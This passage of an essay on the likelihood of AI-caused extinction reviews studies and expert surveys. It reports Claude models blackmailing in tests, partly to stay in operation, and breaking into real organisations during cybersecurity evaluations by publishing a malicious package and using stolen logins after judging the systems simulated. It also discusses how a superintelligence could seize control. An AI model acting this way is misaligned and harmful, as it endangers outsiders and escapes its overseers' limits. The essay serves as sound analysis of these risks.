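Critics objected that the stories left few harmless ways to reach the goal and put the compromising information in plain view, so a model trained on thousands of thrillers might just be continuing the plot. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human-like intentions.

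In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Play-acting does not easily explain this difference. The tests show that models can choose serious harm as a means to an end, including staying in operation, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

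### Intrusions into real systems

More realistic evidence came from an accident. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

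In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. It had also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran that part of the transcript.

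Anthropic's September assessment identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in only about 1% of its actions.

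The researchers then re-ran parts of the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point in the transcript, this evidence raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

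Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task in the four incidents. These findings do not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in that incident after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

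Anthropic also built a simulated version of the situation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that the environment was fake. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

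These results support a limited form of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 sought accounts, money and access because its task seemed to require them, and it would harm outsiders to get them. But it showed no sign of trying to keep these things for later or to stay in operation for its own sake. Some of the models tried to end the task, which is the opposite of avoiding shutdown.

The incidents also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments, because they show that knowing the right answer may not reliably control what a model does. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that language models understand which goals don't justify every means. But Mythos 5 wrote that uploading such a package to the real repository would not be acceptable, then decided that the repository was probably simulated and later uploaded it.

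A system could therefore value people and still harm them. When researchers paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, its answer was 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. If v is 1,000 units in the rule for weighing the premises, but the system puts only a 2% chance on the people being real, it would act as if v were 20. Such biased reasoning could remove most of the protection that a concern for people provides.

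### From intelligence to control

The Mythos 5 incident also shows how hard it can be for an intelligent system to gain control. The model had settled on its plan by about its 70th action but did not publish the package until about its 1,400th, mainly because it had trouble registering an account. The repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software for threats.

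A superintelligence would be much better at getting past such obstacles, but cleverness alone wouldn't overcome some of them. It would need materials, factories and electricity, and many of its plans would need experiments that take time. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. People will also have AI among their tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, and defenders could use it to find weaknesses first.

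Other AI systems might also resist a takeover. If several companies have systems of similar ability with different goals, each system has reason to stop another from taking everything. This doesn't protect people if the systems can agree to divide the gains among themselves and leave people out, if one system is far ahead, or if the apparent rivals are copies of one model with the same aims.

The main reply to these obstacles is that a superintelligence would be many copies rather than one clever individual, and the copies could work on many plans at once. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems can copy themselves and could come to far outnumber people. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents at OpenAI alone gives an idea of the scale.

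Having many copies helps a system less if failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each attempt to seize control has a 0.1% chance of success. A thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. But suppose each failure also has a 1% chance of alerting people, who then shut down every copy. The chance of succeeding before the shutdown is then at most about 9%, however many copies there are. People's safety would depend heavily on whether they noticed failed attempts and could respond. A superintelligence might also improve its odds by waiting for a better opportunity.

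Current systems appear to be well short of this level. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously. The intrusions Anthropic disclosed later that year were harmful but limited. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The testers had left those safeguards off, as is usual in such tests.

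A system might never need to seize control if people had already given it up, as in the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Each factory, power grid or weapon that people hand over to AI is one less that a hostile system would have to seize. Keeping separate controls, and staff who can run essential services without AI, would help people keep some power even if machines became much more intelligent. However, companies would have to pay for skills and equipment they rarely used.

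## How likely experts think such an outcome is, and why they disagree

Donald Michie's 1973 poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Later pollsters asked for percentages, and experts' answers have ranged from almost zero to more than 99%.

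### What respondents said

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom told survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, a machine able to do most jobs as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. They then asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, giving an average of 18% to "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 24% to "Extremely good".

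People from the AGI conferences gave the worst outcome an average probability of 24%, compared with 18% among those from the philosophy conference, 8% among the most cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The AGI conferences supplied the most replies, so they raised the overall average, just as they had made the overall estimate of the arrival date earlier.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about their stricter version of HLMI, and the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability that future AI advances would cause this was 5%, whether or not the question specified the next 100 years. The median probability that human inability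 to control advanced AI would cause it was 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

The 10% estimate for extinction through losing control of AI is odd because it is higher than the estimate for extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control. No respondent saw more than one of the three questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

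About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Superforecasters have usually given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the median expert put it at 3%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least 10% of people within five years, the median was 2% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

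In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely a catastrophe of that size is. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The superforecasters' latest median estimate for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, was 70%, against 62% for the experts. Yet when the institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, 70% of superforecasters expected it to be positive.

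People who work on these risks give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

Some prominent people publish a personal estimate of this risk, known in the industry as p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

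### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Respondents | Outcome | Assumption | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Existential catastrophe | HLMI exists | None | Mean 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extremely bad, such as extinction | HLMI exists | None | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16% |
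| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, from AI advances | None | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | None | 2100 | Median 0.4% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | None | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
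| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Rapid progress by 2030 | 2100 | Median 10% |

Some of these figures apply only if a particular kind of AI is built. If someone thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe from HLMI is about 14%. The summit question has a different problem, because it doesn't mention AI. One respondent's figure came mostly from the after-effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation.

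Most of the questions also combine extinction with disempowerment. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, though they thought such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still strongly influenced it. AI Impacts concedes that its surveys can't separate the two outcomes, and that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore overstate what the median researcher said.

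The respondents also differ. The summit's organisers invited people who work on existential risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is tiny. The surveys are years apart, too. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys' questions were too different to measure a change in opinion, but the 2023 estimates of catastrophe may be out of date.

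*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers one of Grace's questions. Their answers don't provide an independent estimate, because the models had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this question.

### Complaints about the largest survey

Several researchers criticised Grace's 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many questions reflected the point of view of people who expect disaster. He objected particularly to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. The objection is fair for the general question on HLMI's impact, but the three extinction questions did not include that assumption, and their medians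 were at least as high.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has campaigned on AI risk. AI Impacts says it spent much of its funding on paying respondents to attract people who had no interest in the subject.

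AI Impacts' best evidence against bias is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who were already very worried therefore can't have produced the headline figure. But the same result supports Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully. Someone who has barely considered the question may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

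Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower if they were first shown the odds of other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that the same would happen with its respondents, because those who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. It also accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, and says they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which they do whatever the right probability is.

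Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, agrees that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk quotes the Anthropic researcher's "within the next decade" correctly, then restates it as "by 2030", which is several years too early.

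A rough figure can still affect people's decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but somebody still has to show that the institute's work would reduce the risk by that much.

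### Multiplying the premises

Experts can disagree modestly about each step of an argument and still end up far apart on its conclusion. Suppose three people estimate how likely each of the five premises of the dispensability argument is to be true in the period up to 2100, assuming the earlier premises are true. The numbers are invented.

| Premise | Worried | Unsure | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
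| A superintelligence exists and pursues goals | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| It does not need human work | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| It does not value people for their own sake | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| People use resources it could use, or might interfere | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| It is able to remove or displace them | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| All five | 36% | 9% | 1.2% |

The unsure person is only 20 percentage points from each of the others on every premise. But the worried person's total is four times the unsure person's and thirty times the doubtful person's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method with his own set of premises and arrived at more than 10%. Reviewers who applied the same model reached different totals, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

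The calculation is easy to get wrong because the premises are connected. Suppose the doubtful person gave the last premise 40% without assuming the others were true. A system that already ran the mines, factories and power stations would be much better able to remove people, so the right figure might be 80%, which would double the total to 2.4%.

The overall probability also depends on how someone divides up the argument. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. The same method can make catastrophe look likely. If humanity's survival required five safeguards to work and each had an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 33%. A reader commenting on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, notes that the worried participants in that project summarised their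 own case in much this way, saying that many things had to go right.

The total risk could be higher, because the product covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out wars fought with AI and a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen without a superintelligent decision-maker. The risk could also be lower, because a system with both a reason and the ability to remove people might still not do it.

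### Which premises each side rejects

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, paired optimistic ones with pessimistic ones, and looked for the points where each pair conflicted. Of the disagreements that didn't merely follow from others, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

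One of their examples is LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. He mainly rejects the last premise of the dispensability argument, that a system could overpower people. Yampolskiy rejects LeCun's assumption that people could recover from a failure. He argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

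Other optimists reject different premises. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because it is engineered rather than evolved. The pessimists' most common argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. They therefore reject the optimists' confidence that designers can choose a system's goals. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

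Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among 22 people who spent eight weeks discussing the question in 2023. Half were worried experts and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

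The two groups also began from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after people arrived.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, and 111 responded, two-thirds of them academics. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated".

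The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear an AI catastrophe have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who find the idea silly. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and were far more worried than the others. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme where Field did the research.

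Field also ran a small experiment to test cause and effect more directly. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' views hardly changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each text, and reading a short excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

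### How far argument changes minds

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a longer conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey used Grace's question about extinction or disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

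The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, a third of the audience raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and 61% didn't change it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. They answered again right after the event, so the survey can't show whether the change lasted. The survey also conflicts with Field's explanation, because people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried before the event.

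Longer discussion changed people's estimates even less in Rosenberg and colleagues' project. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together, but expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

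That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without help. The sceptics said real demonstrations would sway them more than theory. The intrusions into real companies' systems in 2026 provided part of what they asked for, but there was no sign of models trying to keep themselves running. A sceptic could still blame the incidents on recklessness and poor test design.
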